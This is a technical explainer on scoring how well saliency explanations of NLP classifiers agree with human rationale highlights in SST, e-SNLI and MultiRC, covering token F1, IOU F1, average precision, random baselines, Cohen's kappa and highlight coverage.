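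After exclusions, each sentence has six annotations, one per group. Papers that reuse the data often give a higher number, because the public release also includes people whom Jakobsen and colleagues excluded. Before exclusions, 207 annotators had annotated ten sentences each, or about eight annotations per sentence. Most of the people excluded had given survey answers that did not match the ethnicity in their Prolific profile.

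Jakobsen and colleagues did not merge the annotations because they wanted to compare the groups. Black annotators under 36 agreed least with the others on sentiment. They also marked the smallest share of the words (25.1%, against 29.6% on average), which tends to lower their overlap with people who mark more. The low agreement therefore does not necessarily mean that they saw different reasons.

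Brandl and Eberle (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, combined the annotations for each sentence into one highlight to compare with the words that language models list as their reasons. They discarded annotations with the wrong label, averaged the rest word by word, and kept words with an average of at least 0.5. This is close to the majority rule for e-SNLI, and it can also leave a highlight empty when people mark different words.

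The other collection has fewer annotators but covers more languages. In *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) took 250 sentences from SST's validation set, translated them into Danish and Italian by machine, and corrected the translations by hand. Two annotators worked on each language. There were four annotators in total, all with linguistic training, so at least one must have worked on more than one language. According to Brandl and Eberle, the annotators received the correct label and looked for text that supported it.

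The annotators marked the spans in each sentence that supported the label, and ranked up to five single words from most to least meaningful. In "A warm, funny, engaging film", for example, the ranking was "funny", "engaging", "warm". For the English sentences, the spans contain 1,250 words and the rankings 770, or about five and three words per sentence. The annotators and sentences were the same, so the difference comes from the instructions. The spans also include connecting words, such as the "and" in "deep and meaningful". Jørgensen and colleagues note that a classifier may not need that word, so an explanation could lose recall by leaving it out.

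The paper gives no rule for merging the two annotators' spans. A word that only one of them marked has an average of exactly 0.5, so the merged highlight is the union of their spans if 0.5 counts as highlighted, and only the words they share if it doesn't.

| | Flattened treebank | Prolific annotators | Trilingual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 9,620 | 263 | 250 per language |
| What people did | Rated phrases | Chose a label, marked all evidence for it | Marked evidence for a given label, ranked up to five words |
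| Annotations per sentence | None of reasons | Six, or about eight with exclusions | Two per language |
| Praise in a negative review | In the highlight if strong | Usually out | Usually out |

The trilingual annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.731 for English, 0.705 for Danish and 0.642 for Italian. The English figure is slightly below e-SNLI's 0.743, but the e-SNLI figure is inflated because it comes from comparing annotations with the majority, so the SST annotators probably agreed more than the e-SNLI annotators did.

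Jørgensen and colleagues also tested whether the highlights helped readers. They gave nine people 28 examples with the spans marked and asked them to guess the sentiment. The readers were right 82% of the time, compared with 70% on plain text. One review that readers found hard without highlights says the film turns a "potentially forgettable formula into something strangely diverting".

The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, both because there were only 28 examples and because the annotators knew the label when they chose the spans. If they mark "strangely diverting" but not "forgettable", a reader can infer that they were collecting evidence for a positive label, so the highlight gives away the answer as well as pointing to the reasons for it. A fairer test would also show readers spans that other annotators had marked as the best evidence for the wrong label, and check whether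 readers still chose the right one.

### One highlight for every candidate answer

A MultiRC highlight consists of the sentences needed to answer its question. Carton and colleagues put the number at two to four. In ERASER's training data, highlights average about 2.3 sentences, and passages are about 15 sentences long.

For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues turned each candidate answer in MultiRC into a separate True-or-False item. This produced 32,091 items from only 539 passages, or about 60 per passage, and the 4,848 test items come from 83 passages. A method that handles one passage badly can therefore lose points on dozens of items, so the results are less certain than they would be if each item had its own passage.

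As the question about children's games showed, each question has one highlight, which all its candidate answers share. Sometimes this does no harm. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) shows an item that asks for the only difference between a mirror image and the real thing. The candidate answer is "It is exactly the same", which is false. According to the passage, "The image in a reflection is reversed", which is as good a reason to reject this candidate as to accept a correct one.

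"Hunting skills" is a harder case because this wrong answer comes from the sentence about big cats, which is outside the highlight. If a classifier compares the candidate answer with that sentence, a faithful explanation has to mark that sentence but gets no credit for it. If the classifier uses the sentences about children for the correct answer instead, its faithful explanations for the two answers don't overlap, so at most one can match the highlight that both answers share.

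However, a method could score perfectly on MultiRC without looking at the candidate answer, because it would only have to find the sentences relevant to the question. High agreement with the MultiRC highlights therefore doesn't show that an explanation depends on the answer being classified.

On MultiRC, correct and incorrect answers to a question share the same highlights, so the choice of sentences cannot reveal the label. This is one advantage over e-SNLI, where the position of the highlights can reveal a neutral label.

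### Whole sentences against single words

Most saliency methods score words, and only a few words in a highlighted sentence may be decisive. In the sentence about the mirror, "reversed" is the most decisive word, but the human highlight covers all seven words. An explanation that marks only "reversed" has perfect precision and a recall of one seventh, and its recall is even lower if the highlight includes other sentences.

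The cost follows directly from the definition of token F1. If an explanation marks m words, all of them inside a highlight of h words, then

$$\text{token F1} = \frac{2m}{m + h}$$

Highlighted sentences in ERASER's training data average 21.5 words, so a typical highlight has about 50 words in a passage of about 300. These are the scores for four explanations of such an item:

| What the explanation marks | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
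|---|---|---|---|
| Eight decisive words in the highlighted sentences | 1 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| One whole highlighted sentence | 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| One highlighted sentence and one irrelevant sentence | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The entire passage | 0.17 | 1 | 0.29 |

An explanation that marks only eight well-chosen words gets a slightly lower F1 than one that marks everything. One that misses half the evidence and adds an irrelevant sentence scores much higher than either. An explanation with perfect precision must mark a third of the highlight, or about 17 words, to reach an F1 of 0.5, and its score is the same whether or not those words are the important ones.

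One fix is to add up the word scores in each sentence and select the sentences with the highest totals, so that sentences are compared with sentences. But totals favor long sentences, and averages penalize a long sentence with one decisive word, so the test partly measures how the scores are combined. Jain and colleagues' system instead selected the unbroken stretch of text with the highest total score. A stretch can begin or end in mid-sentence, but it resembles MultiRC's highlights more than scattered words do. DeYoung and colleagues concluded from the variety in their benchmark that the field needs models that can adapt the size of the pieces they select to the task.

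Whole sentences are still useful because a reader who sees only "reversed" doesn't know what was reversed. Jain and colleagues asked people to rate how easy different selections from MultiRC were to read, from 1 to 5. Random words averaged 2.39, a random unbroken stretch 3.49, and the human highlights 4.16. Although the highlighted sentences are a poor standard for deciding which words influenced a classifier, they are a good standard for what to show a reader.

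### Checks on the MultiRC highlights

To measure the reliability of the MultiRC highlights, members of DeYoung and colleagues' team marked 99 documents again and compared their marks with the existing highlights. Cohen's kappa was 0.728, with a precision of 0.695, a recall of 0.910 and a token F1 of 0.749. This F1 is higher than the 0.67 or so that two e-SNLI annotators would probably reach with each other, which is the fair comparison because the new marks were not used to create the existing highlights.

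Precision and recall presumably compare the team's marks with the original highlights. If so, the team found 91% of the originally highlighted text, but about 30% of what they marked was outside it. Dividing recall by precision suggests that they marked roughly 1.3 times as much text as the original annotators. Either the team marked text too freely or the original highlights omit some relevant sentences. Omissions would count against ERASER's description of MultiRC as more or less complete by default, and would mean that explanations sometimes lose precision for finding real evidence.

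Agreement also varied widely between documents, with a standard deviation of 0.268 for kappa. Marking whole sentences makes this likely, because two people who disagree about one sentence disagree about some 20 words at once. A highlight has only two or three sentences, so one disagreement changes the score a lot.

To test the highlights, Jain and colleagues took 100 random items from the test set and showed crowd workers the question, the candidate answer and only the highlighted part of the passage. Three workers judged whether each answer was true or false, and their majority vote was right 87% of the time. The workers rated their confidence at 3.50 out of 4. With a random unbroken stretch of the passage instead of the highlight, accuracy was 65%, and with random scattered words it was 58%.

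A gap of 22 points on 100 items is too large to be chance. Annotators also cannot have given away the label through their highlights, as they could in the SST test, because true and false answers share the same highlights. The highlighted sentences do help people judge the answers. For comparison, a classifier that Jain and colleagues trained on full passages reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for True and False) of only 0.68. Newer models do far better, but many of the published agreement scores on MultiRC come from classifiers of about that quality, which often failed to use evidence that people found sufficient.

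The remaining 13% of errors are hard to attribute. Some highlights may omit a necessary sentence, some labels may be wrong, and some workers may have been careless. The study did not include a group of workers who saw the full passage, which would have shown how many errors were due to the missing text.

False answers also make the 87% harder to interpret. Someone who reads only that children learn to follow rules and work together will correctly reject "hunting skills", because nothing they read supports it. But the sentences do not refute the answer, and an irrelevant sentence would have led to the same verdict. Accuracy on the true answers alone would better measure how much evidence the highlights contain. To test whether the highlights are complete, people would need to see the passage with the highlighted sentences removed. If they could still recognize the correct answers, the unmarked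 text would contain evidence that the highlights miss.

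## How agreement with human highlights is scored

To measure how well saliency scores agree with human highlights, researchers first convert the scores to the units that people highlighted and decide how to handle negative scores and special tokens. They then rank the words or select some of them, and compare the result with the highlight. Different researchers make different choices at each step, sometimes under the same metric name, so the same explanation can get very different scores.

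The couch pair from e-SNLI works as a test case. It has 24 words, and the human highlight is "sits" and "laying". Suppose that a saliency method ranks "laying" first, then "couch", "man", "sits" and "down", with the other 19 words behind them. (The ranking is invented. "Couch" and "man" occur in both sentences, and here they are the copies in the premise.)

### From tokens to words

Language models split text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. BERT, the model used in many of these studies, splits "empty-handed" into "empty", "-" and "handed". A saliency method scores each of the three tokens, but the annotator highlighted one word.

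One solution is to split the human highlight into tokens as well. EvalxNLP, a toolkit for comparing saliency methods, takes the highlight as a list with a 1 or a 0 for every token. Its documentation page *Benchmarking* gives the example "Worst experience I've ever had!!", which has five words and a list of 11 entries. BERT's tokenizer also produces 11 tokens for this sentence, counting the markers it adds at the start and end. If the list follows that tokenizer, it marks "I" and the apostrophe but not "ve", and only one of the two exclamation marks. Such slips are easy to make by hand. Splitting the highlight also gives a word with three tokens three times the weight of a word with one.

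The alternative is to combine the token scores into a word score, usually by adding or averaging. If the parts of "empty-handed" score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the word gets 0.6 by adding and 0.2 by averaging. A single-token word that scores 0.4, such as "stick", ranks below "empty-handed" if scores are added and above it if they are averaged. Adding makes sense for Integrated Gradients, whose scores are parts of a total. It makes less sense for L2 norms, which are never negative, so words with more tokens tend to get higher sums.

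Gradient methods produce hundreds of values per token, which have to be combined into one score before agreement can be scored. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) measured the effect of this choice on e-SNLI using MAP, a ranking score from 0 to 1. Input×Gradient scored 0.395 when they averaged the values and 0.651 when they took the L2 norm. Although the classifiers and gradients were the same, this gap is larger than most of the gaps between different methods in their study.

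### Negative scores and special tokens

Many methods give a negative score to a word that counts against the label. An evaluator can rank such words last, rank all words by absolute value, or set the negative scores to zero. The best choice depends on what people highlighted. Annotators who look for evidence that a review is negative usually don't highlight praise, so words of praise should rank last. The flattened SST highlights include strong praise regardless of the label, so ranking by absolute value would probably match them better.

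Special tokens are a separate problem because annotators could not have highlighted them, but they can get high saliency scores. BERT adds a marker at each end of the input and a separator between the two sentences of a pair. Brandl and Eberle found that gradient-based explanations of instruction-tuned language models tend to emphasize structural and formatting tokens.

ferret, another toolkit, has one option that sets negative scores to zero and another that drops the first and last tokens. The second option leaves the separator of a sentence pair in the ranking. Dropping all special tokens is reasonable when the purpose is to compare explanations with human highlights, since there is nothing to compare those tokens with. It also removes information, because a classifier may really have relied on them.

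### Precision, recall and token F1

The simplest scores compare two sets of words. If E is the set that the explanation marks and H is the human highlight, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap H|}{|E|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap H|}{|H|} \qquad \text{token F1} = \frac{2\,|E \cap H|}{|E| + |H|}$$

The last expression is the harmonic mean of the first two. The top two words in the example are "laying" and "couch", so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. With the top five words, recall rises to 1, precision falls to 0.4, and F1 is 0.57.

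The evaluator therefore needs a rule for where to cut the ranking. According to EvalxNLP's *Evaluation Metrics*, the toolkit keeps the top K tokens with positive scores, where K is the average length of the human highlights in the dataset. If that average is five, an explanation of the couch pair can mark up to five tokens, and if it marks all five, its precision is at most 0.4. Zaman and Belinkov instead used a fixed threshold to make selections for a new multilingual dataset. They kept every word that scored above 0.167, the value that had given the best F1 on e-SNLI, so the number of words could vary from text to text.

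One can score a whole dataset by averaging the F1 scores of its texts or by pooling their words and computing a single F1. Suppose an explanation matches a two-word highlight exactly, for an F1 of 1. On a second, longer text, the explanation and the highlight have 50 words each but share only five, for an F1 of 0.1. The average of the two scores is 0.55. Pooling the words gives seven shared words out of 52 on each side, for an F1 of 0.13. EvalxNLP averages over texts, while ferret offers both methods and averages by default.

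Readers also cannot calculate an average F1 from average precision and average recall. For e-SNLI's annotators, the mean precision and mean recall that DeYoung and colleagues report have a harmonic mean of 0.832, but the mean F1 is 0.799.

### IOU F1 and its versions

Token F1 ignores whether the marked words are next to each other. IOU F1 compares spans, which are unbroken runs of marked words. DeYoung and colleagues considered requiring exact matches too harsh, since one extra word spoils the match but usually not the meaning. They borrowed intersection over union from computer vision to give credit for partial matches:

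$$\text{IOU}(a, b) = \frac{|a \cap b|}{|a \cup b|}$$

A predicted span matches a human span if their IOU is more than 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted spans that have a match, recall is the share of human spans that have a match, and IOU F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Requiring more than half overlap prevents a predicted span from matching two spans in the same highlight, because those spans do not overlap and it cannot share more than half of its words with both. *A sharper definition of alignment for Panoptic Quality*, a paper about scoring how a whole is divided into segments, explains that F1 works for partial matches if every predicted segment has at most one partner, and vice versa.

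For the top two words, IOU F1 is 0.5, because only "laying" matches. The top five words form three predicted spans, "man sits", "couch" and "laying down", because "man" and "sits" are adjacent in the premise and "laying" and "down" are adjacent in the hypothesis. "Man sits" has an IOU of exactly 0.5 with "sits", as does "laying down" with "laying". The rule as DeYoung and colleagues word it requires an IOU above 0.5, so nothing matches and the score is 0, even though the explanation contains both highlighted words. If exactly 0.5 were enough, two of the three predicted spans and both human spans would match, and the score would be 0.8.

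Other sources use the name, or the same overlap measure, for different calculations. EvalxNLP treats all the marked words in a text as one set and reports the share of texts in which the IOU is at least 0.5. This is not an F1 score, since it involves neither precision nor recall. ferret reports the IOU itself with no threshold. In Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, a study of hate-speech detection, the formula is 2·IOU/(1 + IOU). Applied to a whole text, that is just another way to write token F1:

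$$\frac{2\,\text{IOU}}{1 + \text{IOU}} = \frac{2\,|E \cap H|}{|E \cup H| + |E \cap H|} = \frac{2\,|E \cap H|}{|E| + |H|}$$

EvalxNLP's published IOU F1 scores differ from its token F1 scores, so the scoring presumably also applied the 50% threshold mentioned elsewhere in the paper. An IOU of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of two thirds, so with that threshold, IOU F1 is the share of texts in which token F1 is at least two thirds.

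| Score for the couch pair | Top two words | Top five words |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| IOU F1 over spans, more than 0.5 required | 0.50 | 0 |
| IOU F1 over spans, exactly 0.5 is enough | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| EvalxNLP's IOU F1 | 0 | 0 |
| ferret's IOU | 0.33 | 0.40 |

It is risky to compare IOU F1 between papers without checking the formula or the code, and risky to compare it between datasets even when the formula is the same, because the effect of an error depends on the length of the human span. One extra word prevents a match with a one-word e-SNLI span, but an explanation that marks only 11 consecutive words of a 21-word MultiRC sentence still matches it. Scattered single words in that sentence would not match, because each is scored as a separate span.

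### Average precision

A score for the whole ranking needs no cut-off. Every possible cut-off has a precision and a recall, and plotting one against the other gives the precision-recall curve. DeYoung and colleagues report the area under this curve, or AUPRC. Average precision (AP) is closely related. It is the precision at each rank where a highlighted word appears, averaged over the highlighted words:

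$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{i=1}^{R} \frac{i}{r_i}$$

Here R is the number of highlighted words and r_i is the rank of the i-th highlighted word, counting from the top of the ranking. In the couch pair, the highlighted words "laying" and "sits" are at ranks 1 and 4, so AP is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all texts. Both Atanasova et al. and Zaman and Belinkov use MAP.

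AP depends most on the top of the ranking. Swapping "laying" and "couch" would lower AP to 0.5, while swapping "sits" and "down" would lower it only to 0.7. Special tokens can lower AP for the same reason. If BERT's separator stayed in the ranking and came first, every word would move down one place and AP would be 0.45.

AP and AUPRC can differ, although the two terms are often used for the same quantity. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, equates AP with the area under the curve when the curve is drawn in steps. ferret instead joins the points with straight lines, which gives 0.71 for the couch pair.

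The difference becomes serious when many words have the same score. If an explanation gives all 24 words a score of zero, its curve has only two points: the conventional starting point, with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and the point where every word is selected, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/24. Joining them with a straight line gives an area of 0.54, even though the explanation contains no information. Using steps gives 0.08. With straight lines, an explanation that scores only "laying" and leaves the rest at zero gets 0.77, more than the 0.71 for the ranking that also has "sits" in fourth place.

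Ties like these are common. They arise when an evaluator sets negative scores to zero and when a LIME explanation gives most words no coefficient. Computing AP in steps is safer for such explanations.

### What a random ranking scores

Bestgen shows that the share of relevant items (here, highlighted words) only approximates the expected AP of a random ranking, and does so poorly for short lists, though people often assume the two are equal. With five items, two of them relevant, the share is 0.40, but AP averages 0.593 across the ten possible patterns. They differ because AP uses precision only at ranks with a relevant item, and that item counts towards its own precision. For example, if the first item is relevant, precision at that rank is 1.

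The exact value is not hard to derive. Let x_k be 1 if people highlighted the word at rank k, and 0 otherwise. Following Aslam, Yilmaz and Pavlu (2004), in *Expected Average Precision*, one can write the sum of the precisions as a sum over pairs of ranks:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{x_k x_j}{k}$$

In a random ranking of n words, the word at any given rank is a highlighted one with probability R/n. Two different ranks both have highlighted words with probability R(R − 1)/(n(n − 1)). For each k, the inner sum has one term where j equals k and k − 1 terms where it does not. The expected value is therefore

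$$E[\text{AP}] = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k} \left[ \frac{R}{n} + (k-1)\,\frac{R(R-1)}{n(n-1)} \right]$$

The sum of 1/k from 1 to n is the harmonic number H_n, and the sum of (k − 1)/k is n − H_n. This leaves

$$E[\text{AP}] = \frac{1}{n} \left[ H_n + \frac{(R-1)(n - H_n)}{n-1} \right]$$

The formula gives 0.593 for Bestgen's example. Resta (2012) had already published a closed-form expression for the same quantity in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*.

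e-SNLI pairs average about 21 words. With 21 words and five of them highlighted, H_21 is about 3.65 and a random ranking has an expected AP of 0.34, well above the 0.24 share of highlighted words. For the couch pair, the expected AP is 0.19 and the share is 0.08. Subtracting R/n from the formula gives the size of the gap:

$$E[\text{AP}] - \frac{R}{n} = \frac{(H_n - 1)(n - R)}{n(n-1)}$$

The gap between the expected AP of a random ranking and the share of words highlighted shrinks as texts get longer. Bestgen found that it is below 0.01 once there are at least 600 items. For a 300-word MultiRC passage with 50 highlighted words, the expected AP is 0.18 and the share is 0.17.

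These values fit the results of DeYoung and colleagues, who gave tokens random scores and averaged ten runs. The average AUPRC was 0.357 on e-SNLI and 0.186 on MultiRC. An AUPRC of 0.4 would thus be only slightly better than chance on e-SNLI but more than twice chance on MultiRC.

Scores on short texts therefore need a random baseline computed on the same texts. The formula is not linear in n, so applying it to a dataset's average lengths gives only a rough value when the texts differ in length. An evaluator should apply it to each text and average the results, or score random rankings as DeYoung and colleagues did. The baseline also has to use the same version of the metric, since connecting the curve's points with straight lines gives a different area than connecting them with steps.

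A baseline does not show how much the scores of random rankings vary. In the couch pair, the two highlighted words can occupy 276 pairs of ranks, and only three of these give an AP of 0.75 or more, so a random ranking would score that high about 1% of the time. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) derives the mean and variance for a version of AP that stops at rank k. The variance is useful for small datasets, such as the 250 SST sentences with highlights in three languages, where a mean AP slightly above the baseline could be due to chance.

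### Kappa against F1

Random selections also score above zero on token F1. F1 is about 0.5 if people highlight half of the words and an explanation marks a random half, and about 0.1 if both shares are a tenth. Brandl and Eberle give this as a reason to prefer Cohen's kappa. They object that F1 doesn't correct for chance and that it depends on the balance between marked and unmarked words, with a higher baseline as the marked share approaches one half.

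Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of words on which the two sides agree, including words that neither marked, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the explanation marks m of n words, people highlighted h, and t words are in both sets, then

$$p_e = \frac{m}{n} \cdot \frac{h}{n} + \frac{n-m}{n} \cdot \frac{n-h}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa = \frac{2(nt - mh)}{n(m+h) - 2mh}$$

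For the top two words of the couch pair, the explanation and the human highlights agree on 22 of the 24 words (92%), but chance alone would give 85% agreement. Kappa is 0.45, not far below the F1 of 0.5. They are close because, by the second formula, kappa approaches 2t/(m + h), which is F1, when a text is much longer than the two selections.

The choice between F1 and kappa matters more when people mark a large share of a short text. If a person and an explanation each mark six words of an 18-word SST sentence and three of those words are shared, F1 is 0.5. Kappa is 0.25, because two shared words would be expected by chance. An explanation that marks the whole text has a kappa of 0, but its F1 can be substantial.

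There are two versions of the chance term. *Evaluation in information retrieval*, a set of teaching notes, squares the pooled share of marked items instead of multiplying the two sides' separate shares, which strictly gives a different statistic, Scott's pi. The two versions give the same score when both sides mark the same number of words. But for an explanation that marks all 24 words of the couch pair, the pooled version gives −0.85 instead of 0.

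Brandl and Eberle compute kappa for each text and average the results. They describe the kappa scores as lower than F1 scores but more robust. Kappa is not very stable on a single short text, so the average needs to cover many texts. In the SST example, one more shared word would raise kappa from 0.25 to 0.5, but F1 only from 0.5 to 0.67.

Kappa does not remove the effect of explanation length either. An explanation that marks five words in the couch pair can score at most 0.51, because people highlighted only two. Kappa also corrects only for marks placed at random, so a script that marked content words would still score above zero on most texts.

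There is a good case for using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, instead of F1 when the texts are short and humans highlight at least a third of the words. For rankings, comparing average precision (AP) with its random baseline serves the same purpose.

### Scores that keep disagreement

All of these scores assume a single human highlight. When several people have annotated a text, evaluators usually keep the words that most of them marked, which Muscato and colleagues call a hard highlight. A soft highlight gives each word a value between 0 and 1 according to how many annotators marked it. Suppose two annotators mark "women" and "men" in the pair "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", and a third marks "running" and "walking". The hard highlight contains only "women" and "men". In the soft highlight, those words each have a value of 0.67, and "running" and "walking"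 each have 0.33.

Token F1 and IOU F1 need hard highlights. For soft ones, Muscato and colleagues use AUPRC and treat the human values as degrees of relevance. They give no formula for this, and an ordinary precision-recall curve requires each word to be either highlighted or not. A simple alternative is to compute AP against each annotator and take the mean. In the example, a ranking that starts with "women" and "men", followed by "running" and "walking", has an AP of 1 for two annotators and 0.42 for the third, for an average of 0.81. Swapping the two pairs lowers the average to 0.61. The majority's reason still counts for more, but an explanation that ranks the other reason first no longer scores zero, as its top two words would under token F1 against the majority's highlights.

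Hard and soft scores can rank models very differently. Muscato and colleagues tested about ten trained models on each of two hate-speech datasets, one in English and one in Portuguese. On the English data, AUPRC had a correlation of 0.01 with IOU F1 and 0.50 with token F1. One model trained on majority highlights had an IOU F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745, while the same kind of model trained on the union of the annotators' highlights had an IOU F1 of 0.495 and an AUPRC of 0.239.

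On the English data, the annotators' average IOU with one another was 0.35. The usual threshold for a match, an IOU above 0.5, therefore requires more agreement from an explanation than the annotators typically reached among themselves.

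## How much text explanations and people mark

Agreement scores depend on how many words people and the explanation mark, as well as which words. Human coverage, h, is the share of an input's words that people highlighted, and explanation coverage, c, is the share that the explanation marks. People highlighted 2 of the 24 words in the couch pair, so h is 8%. An explanation that marks the top five words of the invented ranking has a c of 21%.

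Coverage is easy to confuse with recall, which counts only the highlighted words. The top five words include both "sits" and "laying", so recall is 100% at a coverage of 21%. The quantities are related, because precision and recall both count the words that the two sides share:

$$c \times \text{precision} = h \times \text{recall}$$

When a paper reports precision, recall and human coverage, a reader can use this equation to estimate how much text the explanations marked.

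### Human coverage in the three datasets

Carton and colleagues found that people highlighted 34.6% of the words in SST, 25.2% in e-SNLI and 22.9% in MultiRC. In e-SNLI, the share varies widely by label, from only 16% for neutral to close to 40% for entailment. Since the three labels are about equally common, contradiction must be near 20% to produce the 25.2% average.

The highlighting rules, which required the most for entailment, probably explain much of this. Neutral highlights are only in the hypothesis, which has about 35% of a pair's words, so covering 16% of the pair means highlighting nearly half of the hypothesis. Highlight length also varied with the kind of reasoning. In the sample that *LITEX* analyzed, highlights were longest where the written explanation pointed to a change in sentence structure, and short where it relied on everyday knowledge.

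Carton and colleagues also report that an average e-SNLI pair has 21.3 words, 5.0 of them highlighted. Dividing these gives 23.5%, not 25.2%. Both figures are correct. The 25.2% is an average of the shares in individual pairs, so every pair counts equally. Dividing the mean lengths gives every word equal weight, so long pairs count for more. If people highlight 4 words in a 10-word pair and 4 in a 40-word pair, the mean share is 25%, but the ratio of the mean lengths is 16%. In general,

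$$\frac{\text{mean highlight length}}{\text{mean text length}} = \bar{h} + \frac{\text{Cov}(n, h)}{\bar{n}}$$

where n is the length of a text and bars denote means. The covariance is negative when people highlight a smaller share of longer texts. In the fact-checking dataset from ERASER, the two figures are 16.7% and 24.0%. The mean share suits an F1 that averages over texts, and the ratio of lengths suits an F1 that pools all the words.

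Other papers give different figures for the same datasets:

| Source | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues (2020) | 34.6% | 25.2% | 22.9% |
| DeYoung and colleagues, training data | – | 27.3% | 17.4% |
| Kamp and colleagues, subword pieces | 46% | 21% | – |
| Atanasova and colleagues, from mean lengths in tokens | – | 19% | – |

Tokenization accounts for some of the differences. Counting punctuation marks as tokens lowers the highlighted share, because people seldom highlight them. DeYoung and colleagues also store the premise and the hypothesis as separate documents and report the highlighted share of each "relevant" document. If a premise without highlights does not count as relevant, leaving it out would raise their e-SNLI figure.

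For MultiRC, the averages probably differ because the 2020 count includes the question and candidate answer and the 2021 count does not. In *What to Learn, and How*, a study of training models on highlights, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) note that the question and answer always belong to the human highlight. They report an average highlight of 52.0 words, compared with 69.8 in the 2020 paper, and the difference of about 18 words is roughly the length of a question and an answer.

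If the human highlight includes the question and answer, an explanation can mark just those 18 or so words and none of the passage, and still get a precision of 1 and a token F1 of about 0.4. To test whether an explanation identifies the evidence, evaluators should score only the passage, where people highlight closer to 17% of the text.

Human coverage, h, also depends on which highlights are used as the standard. The union of e-SNLI's three highlights is about one and a half times as long as a single highlight, so using it would raise h from about 25% to about 38%.

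### How coverage limits token F1

Suppose people highlighted hn of a text's n words and an explanation marks cn words at random. Each marked word has a probability h of being highlighted, so expected precision is h. Each highlighted word has a probability c of being marked, so expected recall is c. The two selections share chn words on average, and the expected score is

$$E[\text{F1}] = \frac{2chn}{cn + hn} = \frac{2hc}{h + c}$$

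If an explanation marks a random fraction c of a text's words and people mark a fraction h, the explanation's expected F1 is 2ch/(c + h). This is exact for a single text if the explanation always marks the same number of words. Random explanations score higher when they mark more words. When people mark 25% of the words, marking a random 10% gives an expected F1 of 0.14, marking a random 50% gives 0.33, and marking every word gives 0.40.

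For an explanation that marks every word, recall is 1 and precision is h:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2h}{1 + h}$$

The best possible score depends on the difference between the two lengths. The selections cannot share more words than the shorter one contains, so

$$\text{F1} \le \frac{2\min(c, h)}{c + h}$$

The table below shows the results of the three formulas for Carton and colleagues' human coverage figures. In the random and best cases, the explanations mark 25% of the words. The contradiction row uses the derived value of 20%.

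| | Human coverage | Random 25% | Everything | Best possible with 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 34.6% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| e-SNLI | 25.2% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| – entailment | 40% | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| – contradiction | 20% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| – neutral | 16% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| MultiRC | 22.9% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.96 |

These values are approximate because they come from putting average coverage into formulas that hold for single texts. The formula for marking everything curves downward, so the true average score is slightly lower than the value in the table. The error can be serious for the best possible score. Based on average coverage in e-SNLI, a 25% selection could score almost 1, but averaging the limits for the three labels gives only 0.81. The real limit is even lower because highlight lengths also vary within each label.

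An F1 of 0.40 on e-SNLI is therefore evidence that an explanation picked out the words people highlighted only if it marked much less than the whole text. For example, Carton, Kanoria and Tan trained a model in two parts, one that selects words and one that classifies from those words alone. One version, which learned only from the labels, with a penalty for selecting too many words, had a precision of 0.282, a recall of 0.726 and an F1 of 0.406 on e-SNLI. People highlighted about 26% of the text in their data, so the model must have selected roughly 67%. Selecting all of it would have given an F1 of 0.41.

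The couch pair shows how much the cut-off matters for a single explanation. The ranking is the same in every row, with "laying" first and "sits" fourth.

| Words marked | Token F1 | Random selection of that length | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 24 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

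The top five words score higher than the top two, 0.57 against 0.50, even though people highlighted exactly two words.

Reporting F1 with explanation coverage and the random score beside it is more informative than dividing each score by the best possible score for its length. After that division, any selection that contains both highlighted words would get the maximum score, whether it is the top five words or the whole text.

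### Ways of setting the length

One option is to cut every ranking at the dataset's average highlight length, as DeYoung and colleagues do in their faithfulness tests. The EvalxNLP toolkit has a similar rule for token F1. Using one number for the whole dataset reveals almost nothing about any particular text, but it fits poorly when highlights vary widely in length. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) report in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that e-SNLI highlights average 4 words, give or take 3. With a cut-off of four, the best possible F1 is 0.40 on a pair with one highlighted word and 0.57 on a pair with ten.

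An evaluator can instead select as many of the explanation's top-ranked words as people highlighted in that text. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, a perfect score is always possible, and a random selection scores h on average, where h is the fraction of the text's words that people highlighted. This is the most direct test of whether a method ranks the right words first. It does not test whether the method can determine how many words matter, because that number comes from the human highlights.

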